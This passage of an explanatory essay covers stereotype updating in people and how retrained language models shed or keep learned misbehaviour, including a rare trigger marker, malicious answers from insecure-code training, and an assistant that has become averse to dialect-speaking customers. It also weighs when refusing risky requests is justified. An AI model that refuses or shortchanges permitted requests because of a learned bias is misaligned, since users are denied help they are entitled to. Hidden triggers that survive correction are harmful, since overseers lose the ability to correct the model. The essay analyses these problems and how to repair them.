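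Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025), in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, measured how much a person has to differ from a group before people see them as separate from it. In the first of seven experiments, 284 people learned the opinions of eight strangers on eight political issues by guessing each answer and then seeing it. Seven of the strangers almost always agreed with one another. The eighth disagreed with them on between 0% and 100% of the issues, depending on the participant. Participants then rated how similar each pair of strangers was, and a statistical model used the ratings to estimate how many groups each participant saw.

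That number averaged 1.6 when the eighth stranger agreed with the rest and 2.4 when the stranger disagreed on everything. At 25% disagreement, people saw the stranger as somewhat different but still one of the group. At about 50%, they began to treat the stranger as separate. This pattern was fairly consistent across the experiments, although in the last one, where participants belonged to the group themselves, the split already appeared at 25%.

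The theory behind the study also predicts what people will expect of a new member. Mild exceptions should make people less sure, and extreme exceptions should leave them as sure as before, because people no longer count those exceptions. This held in only two of the seven experiments, those in which participants were part of the group. In one of them, participants could not learn who the dissenters were because the disagreement moved randomly from person to person, but the other did not have this flaw.

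The strangers had political opinions and no record of bad behaviour, so the study doesn't directly show how to remove a prejudice. Its practical suggestion fits older research that Martinez and colleagues review. Stereotypes change more when many members depart from them a little than when one departs completely, at least if people see the group as fairly uniform. A dozen ordinary, civil customers who speak a dialect should therefore improve its reputation more than one exceptionally kind customer.

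Neural networks can memorise the exceptions and keep the rule, which is similar to subtyping. The results of retraining language models vary widely.

| What the model had learned | Corrective data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, from insecure code (Wang and colleagues) | 120 examples of secure code | Nearly all of the misbehaviour disappeared |
| Risky financial advice (Rao and colleagues) | Good advice of similar length | Most of the rapid recovery disappeared |
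| One user's taste in summaries (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Feedback with the opposite taste | Quick reversal |
| A rare marker linked to odd behaviour (Souly and colleagues) | Ordinary text | Slow weakening, at least in some cases |
| Harmful advice to a few users (Williams and colleagues) | General safety examples, mixed in during training | Hardly any change |

The studies used different models and measures, so the comparison is rough, but correction seems to have worked best when the new data covered the same kind of input as the old. General lessons in fairness may therefore do little for dialect speakers. The company would do better to train the assistant on many ordinary conversations with polite dialect speakers, with answers as long as those it gives everyone else. It should then test the assistant on dialect speakers who were not in that data, in case it has only memorised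 the speakers it was trained on.

A repaired model may also have kept the association in a weaker form. Researchers could check by exposing it to one more hostile customer from the same town, and doing the same with a model that had never encountered one. If the repaired model becomes averse much more quickly, the repair was superficial.

### When the marker does carry information

The main objection to correcting such an aversion is that some markers do predict risk, and a system that ignores them will let people come to harm. Suppose that one in 1,000 requests to move a phone number to a new SIM card is fraudulent, but the rate is one in 100 among customers who write in a particular way. A company that forbids its assistant to take writing style into account seems to be protecting fraudsters.

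How much caution a risk justifies depends on the stakes. If p is the probability that a request is malicious, refusing makes sense when

p × harm of helping a malicious person > (1 − p) × benefit of helping an honest one.

When the risk is 17%, as it is after three hostile dialect speakers, refusing is right only if the harm is almost five times the benefit. Instructions on how to cancel a contract plainly don't meet that condition. Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion in its guidance by asking Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are harmless enough to grant even if most senders have bad intentions.

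In the SIM card case, the marker changes the decision only if the harm of a fraud is between about 100 and 1,000 times the benefit of an honest transfer. If the harm is smaller, the company can help everyone. If it is larger, even the ordinary risk is too high, and the company should check everyone.

Even within the range, evidence about the individual usually works better than the marker. Suppose an identity check passes 95% of honest customers and 1% of fraudsters. A member of the riskier group who passes has a fraud risk of about one in 9,400, far below the one in 1,000 for an average unchecked customer. The check takes a few minutes and fails 5% of honest people, who then need another way to prove who they are.

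The company also needs good evidence that the marker predicts hostility. It would need about 185 conversations with a group to distinguish a 10% rate of hostile conversations from the known base rate of 5%, with the same 80% power. Those conversations would have to be a fair sample, judged by a reliable reviewer. Three bad conversations are far too few, and partial pooling keeps the group's estimate closer to the overall rate until more data arrive.

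The objection still holds in part when the stakes are high, nobody can check the individual, and the decision can't wait. Using an accurate marker may then prevent harm, but it does so by harming innocent people who share the marker. Statistics can measure that trade-off but can't determine who should bear the harm, and the law often forbids using characteristics such as race or nationality in this way. Under Anthropic's guidance, Claude should not take part in such illegal discrimination, even if the business that deploys it asks. Where the law allows a marker, people should write the rule down, state the evidence for it and set a date to review it. An aversion that an assistant has picked up from its customers has none of these safeguards, even when it is accurate.
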